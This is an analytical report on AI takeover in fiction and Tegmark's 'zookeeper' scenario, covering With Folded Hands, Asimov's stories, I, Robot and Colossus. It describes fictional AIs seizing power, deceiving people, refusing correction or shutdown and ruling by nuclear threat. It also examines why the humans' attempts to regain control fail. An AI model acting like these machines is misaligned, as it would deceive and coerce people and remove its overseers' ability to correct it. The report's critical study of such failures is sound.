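# AI Takeover in Film and Fiction, and the "Zookeeper" Scenario in Which Machines Keep Humans as Managed Animals

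## What the zookeeper scenario is and where it came from

The zookeeper scenario is a hypothetical future in which an artificial intelligence (AI) has complete power over the world and keeps some people alive, roughly as a zoo keeps animals. The name comes from physicist Max Tegmark's popular book *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve ways the next few thousand years might go. Storytellers used versions of the idea long before it had a name. In many films about machines taking power, the machines win but people survive under guard, on farms, in comfort or under a new ruler.

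### Tegmark's twelve futures

Most of the twelve scenarios involve superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In three scenarios, humanity ends: AIs exterminate people ("conquerors"), AIs replace people so gently that the last generation regards the AIs as its children ("descendants"), or people destroy themselves before anyone builds a superintelligence ("self-destruction"). In four more, something holds the technology back: an AI whose only job is to prevent a rival ("gatekeeper"), a human surveillance state ("1984"), a return to pre-technological life ("reversion"), or a society without property in which nobody has much reason to build a superintelligence ("egalitarian utopia").

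That leaves five futures in which people and superintelligence coexist. In the "enslaved god" future, people confine the AI and use it, while in the "libertarian utopia", property rights keep the peace. A single AI is in charge in the "benevolent dictator", "protector god" and "zookeeper" futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, lists all twelve futures and repeats the book's one-line summary of the zookeeper future, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive and they "lament their fate" as zoo animals.

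Tegmark offers two routes by which a superintelligent AI might come to keep humans. On one, the AI has no need of people, but keeping them would take very little of its resources. It may want a small breeding population as an entertaining curiosity, for the same reason people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. People design zoos to please the visitors more than the pandas, so life in the human zoo would be worse than the AI could make it.

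The other route begins with a friendly AI whose builders give it the goal of keeping at least a billion people safe and happy while it improves itself. It meets this goal literally by confining them in a zoo-like "happiness factory", where they get food, medical care, virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth and the cosmos for other purposes. People in the two zoos might not notice much difference, even though the first AI never aimed at their good and the second did what its makers asked. Tegmark's summary at the end of the chapter classifies the zookeeper as "friendly AI", along with the dictator and the protector god. That label fits the happiness factory better than the first version, in which the AI keeps humans as we keep pandas.

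A conqueror AI kills everyone. It may see people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, it may worry about their hydrogen bombs, or it may have reasons nobody could guess. Tegmark compares humanity's position to that of elephants 100,000 years ago, which could hardly have foreseen that people would one day kill them to carve their tusks into status symbols. A zookeeper AI may be just as powerful and just as indifferent to human wishes, but it has some use for living people, however slight. Researchers disagree about whether a real AI would have any such use.

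The benevolent dictator is harder to tell apart from the zookeeper. It runs the world by strict rules meant to maximise human happiness, using a subtle definition of happiness that its makers gave it. Everybody wears a bracelet that can watch, sedate, punish or execute the wearer. In exchange there is no poverty or disease and almost no crime, and people choose among sectors of the Earth devoted to learning, art, religion, games or plain hedonism. Most of them approve. Tegmark nevertheless calls this world "a highly enriched zoo environment", and he expects residents to complain that the AI limits how many children they may have, that it has already made every discovery, and that any challenge they set themselves is only entertainment. The dictator differs from the zookeeper in its purpose, since it manages people for their benefit rather than its own.

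A protector god stays hidden and steps in only where it can do so without spoiling people's feeling that they run their own lives, and many of them doubt that it exists. Tegmark suggests that a protector god in the 1930s might have given Hitler a stroke. To stay hidden, the AI must let some preventable suffering happen and hold back technology that people could not plausibly have invented themselves. Tegmark ranks the three rulers by the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from food and safety up to meaning and purpose. The protector god attends to meaning, the dictator to education and fun, and the zookeeper to bodily needs, safety and enough variety to keep its specimens interesting to watch.

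The institute polled readers on these futures. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people to fill in the book's online questionnaire, which asked, among other things, which of the twelve they preferred. According to SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0*, the egalitarian utopia was the favourite; the guide gives no percentages and no placing for the zookeeper scenario. People who seek out a book's website are a poor sample of the public, but the result is at least suggestive, since the egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence and its people remain "masters of their own destiny", as Tegmark puts it.

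### People as the machines' domestic animals

The idea that people could live under machines as animals live under people goes back at least to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about evolving machines, recounts that Butler got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving and began writing about it for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, and evolving far faster. He writes that people are breeding their own successors and will in time be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

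Butler then argues that this would be no bad thing. People generally treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly because they depend on them. Machines, he says, will likewise depend on people to feed them, mend them, bury their dead and above all build the next generation, so they will look after people too. Man will probably be better off domesticated than he is "in his present wild state". The passage is heavily ironic (Butler also claims in it that meat-eating has on balance made farm animals happier), and he ends the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine. But the reasoning about dependence is sound within a limit that Butler identifies. It holds only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, after which they could do without people and would no longer have this reason to treat them kindly.

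Butler reworked the letter into "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Darwin took offence. People often confuse the two texts. A much-quoted line from the novel, in which the machines "rule us with a rod of iron" but will not eat us, is sometimes misdated to 1863. The letter has only the milder remark that machines cannot kill and eat people "as we do sheep".

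A century later, computer scientists were comparing humans under machine rule to pets rather than livestock. In 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long article on Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find its way around a room and push blocks. Darrach also interviewed Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky told him that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would live on only because the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said.

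The sentence appears in the article as it is usually quoted. It is less certain that Minsky said it in those words, because he later protested that the magazine had misquoted him. Darrach was also an excitable witness, who reports getting gooseflesh at the thought that the robot was thinking what he was thinking. The surrounding passage is more sober. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved before anyone put computers in charge of systems that society needs to survive. They saw the danger in a machine that rates its own efficiency above its ethical instructions, which it could do without malice.

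The most popular version is attributed to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* quotes him in a single sentence as foreseeing a time when people will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adding, "and I'm rooting for the machines". The quote is credited to an interview in *Omni* magazine. That wording was already circulating when Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, forwarded it to a mailing list. Fehlinger got it from a friend who had found it in an obituary newsgroup.

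The interview is real, and the online quotation collection *Claude Elwood Shannon* reproduces text from it. Asked whether robots will ever be complex enough to be friends of people, Shannon says he thinks so. He sees no limit to what machines can do and can imagine a future "when we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". The interviewer then asks about a robot president, and Shannon says nothing in this text about rooting for the machines. A later printing of the conversation, Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, carries a note that *Omni* had published it in slightly different form. The rooting remark may therefore come from the magazine's version, or someone may have joined two separate remarks. The comparison with dogs is well attested, but the rooting remark is doubtful, at least as part of the same sentence. It also fits badly with Scientific American's *Profile of Claude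 Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which says he believed machines can think but doubted that they "would take over".

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, revived the comparison to pets in 2015. That spring, newspapers quoted him wondering whether people would become gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, and by the summer he sounded fairly content with the idea of being a pet. He made these remarks off the cuff and gave no argument for them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists him among the first signatories of a call to prohibit superintelligence, which suggests that his contentment had limits.

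Over this century and a half, the scenario stays much the same, but the machines have less and less reason to be kind. Butler's machines look after people because they need them. In Minsky's version, humans are kept as pets only if they are lucky, and in Tegmark's, they are kept because humans need few resources and are mildly interesting.

### The basic terms

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain effective power over the world and humans can no longer take it back. It doesn't have to look like a war. Suppose AI systems run the power grids, payment networks and armed drones of every large country. If parliaments still meet but their votes can't change what the systems do, a takeover has happened.

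A superintelligence would outdo the best chess player, the best chemist and the best diplomat, each at their own work. A chess program that beats the world champion is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity intended. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gives the example of an AI that is told to maximise the happiness people report and could do so by putting everybody on a morphine drip. Harm can also be a side effect of an unrelated goal. In another of the book's examples, an engineer building a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

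A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days to months, too quick for institutions to respond. Minsky's forecast in *Life* describes one in which a machine with the general intelligence of an average person begins to educate itself, reaches genius level in a few months, and has incalculable powers a few months after that. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, imagines a slower takeoff in which AI reaches the average human level in 2070, Einstein's level in 2120, and a level far beyond Einstein's by 2190. The slower pace would give people decades to test the machines and adapt their laws.

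Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems that matter. This can happen even if the off switch still exists. When Darrach asked why people couldn't just unplug a computer that got out of hand, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence is like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave it at the mercy of its rivals. Humans can lose control this way before any machine takes over, or without one ever doing so.

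Few stories match Tegmark's zoo exactly, so this report uses the wider term "managed population". It means a group of people who are kept alive while machines control their numbers, movements or choices, for whatever reason. The term covers the zoo, Butler's domesticated servants and the contented citizens under the benevolent dictator.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions bring out how such futures differ, and they work as well on a film as on a thought experiment.

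After a takeover, an AI may keep people alive because it values them, because it is following an order that mentions them, or because its real aim happens to require them. In Tegmark's zoo, the AI keeps humans either out of curiosity or because it was given a badly chosen target of a billion happy people. The two cases would call for different remedies, since the second AI obeys its orders correctly and the problem is the orders themselves.

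Tegmark expects a rapid rise in machine intelligence to produce a single world power and a slow one to produce many rivals in some kind of balance. A single power can keep all of humanity in one zoo, with no rival left to object. If there are several powers, people might still be able to play one off against another.

The machine may use people as servants, exhibits, hostages or raw material, or it may have no use for them at all. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, thinks a runaway AI might well ignore humanity the way people ignore the bacteria in their gut. The use the machine has for people affects how long the arrangement can last because, as Butler saw, people kept for their usefulness are safe only until the machine finds a better tool.

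For people kept by machines, food and safety matter less than whether they know who rules them, whether they can leave, and who decides how many children they have. Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), which Tegmark discusses, shows that people can be comfortable and safe without this knowledge or control. Its unemployed Americans are fed and healthy, but they live in cramped housing run by robots, with contraceptives in the drinking water, until most of them have died out.

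## With Folded Hands (1947) and I, Robot (2004): robots that protect people by confining them

Tegmark's "happiness factory" begins with a friendly AI that follows its instructions too literally. Jack Williamson wrote about this kind of failure seventy years before *Life 3.0*, in his novelette *With Folded Hands*, published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its robots, called humanoids, bear no malice and need nothing from people. They look after humanity because their inventor built them to follow the Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

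### The humanoids come to Two Rivers

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new showroom run by small, black, graceful robots that already know his name. A single computer, the Central, controls them all from a distant planet called Wing IV.

The humanoids take over the town without a fight. They offer every household a free trial and ask for the owner's property in exchange for permanent service. Underhill's salesmen start to quit, and his bank, which has just received a large deposit from the humanoids, refuses him further credit. He goes bankrupt in a court where every judge and lawyer already has a humanoid assistant. When he refuses to sign over his business, a humanoid tells him he has no real choice, because human enterprise is "no longer necessary".

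The humanoids then begin to ban things they consider dangerous. A humanoid policeman stops Underhill for running a light and tells him that driving is much too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Humanoids rebuild his house with doors and windows that only they can open and taps he can't turn, because somebody might fall out or drown himself. They take away his tools and his son's football and skates. When he sarcastically asks for wooden blocks, they tell him that wood is dangerously hard and may splinter, but that he can have soft plastic ones. His wife, Aurora, loses her stove, needles and car. They also take her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life, and her novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Their daughter, Gay, who wanted to be a great musician, gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden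 it, because her humanoid teachers play so well that she sees no use in trying.

On worlds where the service is complete, the humanoids have also forbidden most active sports, as well as science, since laboratories can produce dangerous things. They ration alcohol, supervise sex and keep anything lethal out of reach, because suicide also violates the Directive. If people remain unhappy, the humanoids use drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery to make them content.

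Underhill learns all this from Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, who turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sledge had discovered a new physical force, other people had turned it into weapons, and the war that followed killed almost everything on Wing IV. He lost faith in people and set out to build machines "able to save men from themselves". He was proud of the result until a man got past the Central's defences and tried to shoot him. The humanoids rushed the attacker to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in bed with no memory of the attempt, whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy.

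Sledge toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate him so much, found a population of "pampered prisoners", and went back to rewrite the Directive. The humanoids wouldn't let him. He had given himself immunity, so that they could not touch or hinder him unless he asked, but they ranked it below the Directive. He went into exile and tried three times to return with weapons, and patrol ships stopped him each time.

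In the apartment over Underhill's garage, Sledge makes a last attempt to destroy the Central from light-years away, using a device that would set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV. Underhill makes some of the parts. Sledge aims the beam, but the humanoids across the alley keep building. One of them walks in and explains that they studied the screen the gunman had used to slip past them and have shielded the Central. They knew about the device and let Sledge finish it because they will need fusion power when their heavy metals run out. Sledge collapses, gives up his immunity and accepts their care.

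The next day Sledge is cheerful, with bandages around his head, and thinks whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job. A humanoid says it has cured him of a brain tumour that had made him believe he was their inventor. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the drive home his humanoid asks whether he is happy. He answers that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation, and he folds his hands on his knees.

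### Williamson's reasons, and the sequel

Williamson explained the story's origins in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991). He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether well-meant inventions might end in disaster. The idea came from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut and a robot companion that gravity, heat and radiation could not hurt. In his notes, he described the theme as the perfect machine that proves perfectly destructive.

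Much later, Williamson saw another source for the story in his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother, afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He loved the people who frustrated him and couldn't hate them, and he came away with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". Authors' accounts of their childhoods deserve some caution, especially from a man who had been through psychoanalysis, but this one fits the story well, since the humanoids, like his mother, are hard to fight because they mean well.

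The sequel, *The Humanoids*, followed in 1948. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments at Duke University on telepathy and similar powers, and he suggested that people might beat the robots by developing them. Williamson read Rhine and was briefly half persuaded. But he had begun the book believing that nothing could destroy perfect machines, and he had planned a much darker ending, in which the humanoids learn the mental powers and use them to brainwash humanity completely. He would have told this ending from the viewpoint of people who were sure they were happy.

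He considered the published version ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He saw reviews from about fifty newspapers and said no two interpreted the ending the same way. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* finds the novel more hopeful than the original story, and a reviewer in Prometheus (2007), a libertarian newsletter, calls the novel an appeal for freedom "whatever the cost". The disagreement is understandable, because once machines can make people sincerely content, readers can no longer tell from a character's contentment whether the ending is happy.

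### Protection as an optimisation problem

The bans in Two Rivers look absurd one by one, but they all follow from a single rule. Suppose a machine decides which activities to permit. For each activity, let *h* be the harm it is likely to cause and *v* the value people place on being free to do it, both measured on the same scale. Let *w* be the weight that the machine gives to freedom compared with harm. The machine permits the activity if

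*w* × *v* ≥ *h*

and forbids it otherwise. If *w* is zero, the left-hand side is zero for everything, however much people love it, and the machine forbids every activity that carries any risk at all.

The numbers in this example are invented. Harm is the hours of healthy life an average person loses to the activity in a year, and value is the hours that person would give up to keep it.

| Activity | Harm | Value | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 1 |
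|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 30 | 20 | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Driving | 12 | 40 | forbid | forbid | permit |
| Cooking | 2 | 30 | forbid | permit | permit |
| Wooden blocks | 0.01 | 5 | forbid | permit | permit |
| Card games | 0 | 10 | permit | permit | permit |

With *w* at 1, people lose about 14 hours a year to accidents and keep freedoms worth 85 hours. With *w* at 0, they lose nothing to accidents but keep only the card games, worth 10 hours. The machine takes away the blocks to save 36 seconds a year. With *w* at only 0.1, people get back their kitchens and their blocks.

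One objection is that bans also do harm by making people miserable. Suppose the machine counts this distress but still gives freedom no weight. Suppose also that losing boxing causes 10 hours' worth of distress, losing driving 15, cooking 8 and the blocks 1. The machine now forbids only boxing, because the distress of losing any of the other activities would outweigh its danger. The total harm is about 24 hours, 14 from accidents and 10 from distress over the boxing ban.

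That settlement fails once the machine learns to operate on brains. If an operation counts as the equivalent of 5 hours and removes all distress, the machine can forbid all four risky activities, operate on everybody and reduce the total from 24 to 5. This is what the humanoids do. Counting people's feelings protects their freedom only as long as changing those feelings is harder than respecting them. The machine has to give weight to the choices themselves, using the value people put on them before the operation, because afterwards people would say they don't miss having those choices.

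Moskowitz's anthology also contains a story about the reverse mistake, Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), in which a faulty home computer gives people what they ask for without regard to harm. It begins answering any question and bypasses the censorship circuits, which it treats as an obstacle to good service. People are soon asking it how to counterfeit money and how to poison a wife.

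The argument against the humanoids is therefore narrower than some of their critics make it. The *Prometheus* reviewer compares them with seat-belt and dietary laws, and Williamson agreed when McCaffery suggested the seat-belt parallel in an interview. But a seat belt prevents a lot of harm and restricts freedom very little, so a machine that gave freedom a lot of weight might still require one. Williamson also said in the interview that total freedom can be as destructive as total control. His story shows what happens when machines give freedom no weight, but it leaves open how much weight they should give it, and people who love boxing will want a different answer from people who don't.

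### Asimov's Machines, a Soviet planet and VIKI

Williamson was answering Isaac Asimov, who had spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* points out that Asimov's stories had already made essentially benevolent robots familiar to readers of *Astounding*. Williamson took a different view of those robots. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second it must obey people unless that conflicts with the First, and under the Third it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares these laws with the Prime Directive and finds that the two make the same basic points. The First Law's clause about inaction leads to what happens in Two Rivers, because a robot that must prevent harm has a reason to take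 away the skates.

Asimov took up the problem himself in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In 2052, four computers called the Machines each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. They have begun to make small mistakes, and Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices that the losses fall on members of an anti-Machine movement, the Society for Humanity. He suspects that its members are disobeying instructions in order to discredit the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, and they are gently removing their opponents from positions of influence. They have widened the First Law to protect humanity as a whole, which allows them to do a little harm to a few people.

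Asimov's Machines are much easier to live under than the humanoids. People keep their kitchens and violins but lose control over where their society is going. They don't know this, because the Machines hide their influence to spare them anger and resistance. This is close to Tegmark's protector god, though the Machines manage more of the world. Byerley is horrified, and Calvin replies that humanity was never in charge of its future, which had always depended on economic and natural forces beyond its control. Her reply is weaker than it sounds because the Machines, unlike a drought, single out their critics and remove them, and those critics were the people most likely to notice if the Machines ever got something wrong.

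In *Teens in the Universe*, a 1975 Soviet film directed by Richard Viktorov, a teenage crew from Earth lands on a planet where only robots remain. The planet's inhabitants had built the robots two centuries earlier, and at first the robots worked well. Then the more advanced robots, the rulers, began trying to improve people. The people they treated became detached from one another and stopped falling in love and having children, and within a century and a half the last of them had died. The only survivors were the crew of a space observatory that the robots couldn't reach. One of their sons guides a rescue party from Earth into the robots' underground city, where the teenagers fake a request for recharging and burn out every robot on the planet.

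These robots wipe out a planet's population without killing anyone. A machine that measures only the condition of living people can record an improvement every year until nobody is left. The humanoids might avoid this, since they intend to serve mankind forever and presumably need people to serve, but their Directive doesn't mention children.

*Star Trek* bought *With Folded Hands*, and Williamson spent a long time on the script with the writer A. E. van Vogt, but the network turned it down. The best-known film version of the idea is *I, Robot* (2004), which takes its title and laws from Asimov and much of its plot from "The Evitable Conflict". In Chicago in 2035, a company has sold a new model of household robot to much of the public. The company's central computer, VIKI, can control all the robots at once. One night they order people indoors and attack those who resist. VIKI explains that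 people wage wars and poison the Earth, that they can't be trusted with their own survival, and that to secure their future "some freedoms must be surrendered" and some people sacrificed.

VIKI presents this as a consequence of the Three Laws. The First Law forbids robots to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. These two prohibitions seldom conflict for an ordinary robot. But VIKI has an army of robots and could prevent a great many deaths, so almost any failure to intervene counts as harmful inaction, and it can only intervene on a large scale by hurting some of the people who resist. VIKI settles the conflict by adding up harm across all of humanity and choosing the smaller total. The laws don't instruct robots to total harm this way. As Asimov worded it, the First Law protects each person separately, and VIKI has turned a limit on what robots may do to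 anyone into a quantity to minimise.

Earlier, the film shows the same arithmetic on a small scale. Detective Spooner, the hero, distrusts robots because one pulled him out of a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown. It had calculated his chance of survival at 45 percent and hers at 11. Many people would accept that reasoning in a rescue, where somebody has to choose whom to save, but reject it as a way of governing a city.

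Asimov later named the duty to humanity the Zeroth Law, which outranks the other three in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). His robots find it hard to apply because they can see an injury to a person, but humanity is an abstraction. The humanoids had a similar rule from the start. One assures Underhill that they cannot injure any human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another".

VIKI is defeated within a night, when the heroes destroy its brain with the help of Sonny, a robot whose inventor had made him able to disobey the laws. The humanoids are better at taking power because they get people to sign agreements, and the Machines are better at it because nobody knows there is anything to resist.

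### A badly specified goal, and what else went wrong

Sledge's own explanation is that he wrote the Directive badly. He says he never meant it "to be applied so thoroughly" and wanted to change it so that people could work, play and risk their lives if they pleased. On this reading the story is a clear case of misalignment, because the machines do exactly what he built them to do, but that isn't what he wanted.

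His account of the early years makes that less convincing. When he designed the humanoids he was sick, alone and disgusted with humanity, and he wanted to protect people from their own mistakes. He helped plan how the humanoids would take over towns like Two Rivers. For a long time the Directive matched his own wishes quite well, though not those of everybody else, whom he hadn't asked. His wishes changed only after a man confronted him with a gun. Better wording would not have helped much before then, because he was choosing the words and thought that freedom was the problem.

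Sledge's more serious mistake was making the Directive permanent. He designed the Central to resist human interference because he expected selfish or fanatical people to misuse it, and he made no lasting exception for himself. When he toured the planet after the shooting, he saw the fault and knew roughly what he wanted to change, but the humanoids overpowered him before he could reach the relays. He had lost control of them well before they came to Two Rivers. A flawed goal is only a nuisance while people can still change the machine, but it becomes permanent if the machine treats every attempt to change it as a danger to mankind.

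The Directive also doesn't forbid lying, and by the end of the story the humanoids lie fluently, inventing a tumour to keep a patient calm. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" hide their influence for much the same reason. In both stories the deception follows from the aim of keeping people safe and calm, and it removes the evidence people would need to object.

Williamson also makes his inventor's task easier by assuming that Sledge can choose a sentence, build it into the relays and rely on the machine to pursue nothing else. Developers shape today's AI systems through training, so an AI could end up with goals that nobody chose and that might not involve people at all.

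## Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970): a computer that enforces peace by threat

Like the humanoids, Colossus, the defence computer in Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), sets out to save people from themselves. The humanoids win people over with free trials and never threaten anyone with death, but Colossus rules by threatening to use nuclear missiles. The President of the United States gives it control of the missiles and announces this to the world, so it doesn't have to seize them.

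### From the handover to the first missile

Charles Forbin has designed Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, to run the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. In a speech transcribed in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019), the President explains that Colossus can absorb more information than any person and has no emotions, so it "cannot act in a sudden fit of temper". He adds that it cannot act at all unless there is a threat. To reassure viewers, Forbin tells them that the machine protects itself and that no human can touch it.

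Colossus soon reports that "there is another system". The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, and the CIA had seen signs of a large project without knowing what it was. Colossus then asks to be linked to Guardian. The message reads so much like an order that Forbin at first suspects his staff of a prank. He refuses, but the President later agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two countries connect their computers out of the same rivalry that led them to build them.

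The computers start with multiplication tables, reach calculus within an hour and then invent a language that only they can read. The two governments, afraid that the machines are trading military secrets, agree to cut the link. When the President refuses to restore it, Colossus answers that "action will be taken" and launches a missile at a Siberian oil complex, while Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas. The Americans reconnect their side, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets act too late to stop the other missile, which destroys the oil complex and a nearby town.

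Both governments lie about what happened, so for a while most of the world doesn't know it is being held hostage. According to the scene-by-scene retelling on the film blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), the President blames a malfunction during a missile test, and the Soviets blame a meteorite that may have killed as many as 6,000 people.

The two machines merge and speak as one. (*Colossus*, an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, mistakenly says the American computer destroys the Soviet one.) The merged machine controls both arsenals, and people have no rival power to play it off against.

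### Why the countermoves fail

Colossus's makers cannot switch it off, because they spent 11,000 man-years making it impenetrable to enemies and kept no way in for themselves. Williamson's Sledge made the same mistake when he fortified the humanoids' Central. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* describes most of the film as believable but questions how anyone could have thought this design was a good idea. The designers had a reason to leave out an off switch, since an enemy could use it or force somebody else to. But that risk is a reason to guard the switch well rather than leave it out.

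Cutting the link fails because the humans have no further action to take against Colossus. It can respond by destroying a town, and the humans have only the missile's flight time to change their minds.

Forbin next flies secretly to Rome to talk with Guardian's designer, Kuprin, where no machine can listen. When Colossus notices that he is missing and demands to know where he is, his staff tell it. It then threatens to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin, and they do. Colossus can do this without robots in Rome because it can threaten the people who have the information and the guns.

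Forbin's colleagues then try to overload Colossus by hiding an attack in a routine test program, though Forbin has already concluded that it has grown too powerful for this to work. Colossus detects the attempt while playing chess with Forbin, orders the execution of the men responsible, and has their bodies left in view for twenty-four hours.

The best of the plans is to have American and Soviet technicians replace the triggers with dummies whenever a missile comes up for servicing, so that the missiles will still fly but the warheads won't explode. This would take three years. Then Colossus orders both countries to aim their missiles at the parts of the world it doesn't yet control. Every warhead has to be serviced for this, and the conspirators are delighted because they can now work much faster. But Colossus has cameras in the silos. It lets the sabotage go on until it has an audience,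 then detonates warheads in both countries.

Even without the cameras, the plan had to succeed almost completely, because Colossus could still rule by threat with a small fraction of its weapons. The real American arsenal peaked in the late 1960s at 31,255 weapons, a figure Sci-fi Interfaces also gives. If technicians had secretly disarmed 99 percent of those, Colossus would have had more than 300 left, enough to destroy every large city in the country.

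### How Colossus keeps its designer

Of the people in the film, Forbin lives most like an animal in a zoo, while most others go on living where they lived before. After his trip to Rome, Colossus puts him under guard at the programming centre and has the staff install cameras and microphones to its own design. He has to give it a tour, showing it which camera covers the hallway and which can follow him around the corner. The display in his quarters turns on its base to face him wherever he stands.

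While Forbin sleeps, Colossus draws up a daily schedule of his meals, exercise and work, which includes building the computer a voice. Hill, in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic ‘70s*, notes that Colossus even sets Forbin's breakfast menu.

Forbin lists the occasions on which people expect privacy, and Colossus rejects them all until Forbin claims that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. Turner Classic Movies' page *The Forbin Project* quotes the negotiation. Colossus asks how many nights a week Forbin requires sex, and Forbin says every night. "Not want. Require," Colossus replies, and Forbin settles for four. A good zookeeper likewise finds out what an animal needs to stay healthy and provides that much. Colossus wants Forbin fit for work and disregards his preferences.

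Colossus watches the couple until they go to bed, and Sci-fi Interfaces' *Unity Vision* describes shots from the computer's point of view as it looks for signs of deception. Colossus knows a great deal about what Forbin needs, but it doesn't guess that he asked for privacy to hide his contact with the resistance. Markham, who falls in love with Forbin while pretending to be his lover, as he does with her, is his messenger. The two plan the sabotage in the only hours that Colossus doesn't record.

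### The offer of peace

Near the end, Colossus takes over the world's television and radio and introduces itself as the voice of World Control. It offers people "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It says that its makers built it to prevent war, that man is his own worst enemy, and that it will restrain him. It admits to killing thousands of people to establish control and save millions later. It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease if people obey, and predicts that in time they will defend it out of self-interest. It says they will lose only their pride, because freedom is an illusion. Afterwards it tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he replies that he never will.

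Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) criticizes the film for never addressing how much an end to war would be worth. The site's longer analysis estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people in human history, and argues that a machine that thinks in numbers would gladly sacrifice a million people to save another billion. That argument needs a forecast of how many people would die without Colossus, which past deaths don't provide, and the number would have to be very large and fairly certain to justify killing anyone now. The same analysis points out that people avoided nuclear war without a machine to rule them, and credits public education, diplomacy and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. Petrov's part suggests that luck helped, so the danger that the film's President describes was real, but that doesn't mean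 submission was the only way to avoid it.

The film also gives little evidence that Colossus can deliver what it promises. Forbin finds a new statement about gravitation in its printouts, but Colossus has done nothing yet about hunger or disease. "Overpopulation" is the most worrying item on its list, since a ruler with missiles could solve that problem by killing people. Its claim that freedom is an illusion is inconsistent with its nuclear threats, which would be unnecessary if people had no freedom to refuse.

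### What a hostage-taker needs

Colossus depends on people much more than its speech suggests. It can launch missiles but can't aim them, so it needs crews to retarget them. People also service the warheads, install the cameras, build its voice and carry out the executions. It plans a larger computer on Crete and leaves people to work out how to move the island's half a million inhabitants. Forbin is to supervise the construction of the new machines. This dependence doesn't protect everyone, though. Colossus needs Forbin and keeps him on a healthy diet, but it has the other chief designer killed.

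A threat also works only if obeying is safer than disobeying. If people expect a missile nine times in ten when they refuse an order and one time in ten when they comply, complying removes most of the danger. If they expect one nine times in ten either way, they have no reason to obey and might as well fight. Someone who rules by threat has to kill some people so that others believe the threat, and spare nearly everyone who obeys. By this standard, shooting down the missile over Texas as soon as the Americans reconnected was good policy. Letting the other one hit Siberia was worse policy because the Soviets said they were trying to reconnect, and their deaths taught others that obedience may not save them. The promise of plenty also encourages obedience by making it less unpleasant.

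Humanity has some bargaining power because Colossus needs people to build on Crete. If it destroyed every city, it would have no workers, and a worldwide refusal to work would put it in real difficulty. But Colossus can punish one city at a time, and each city has good reason to give in before the others do.

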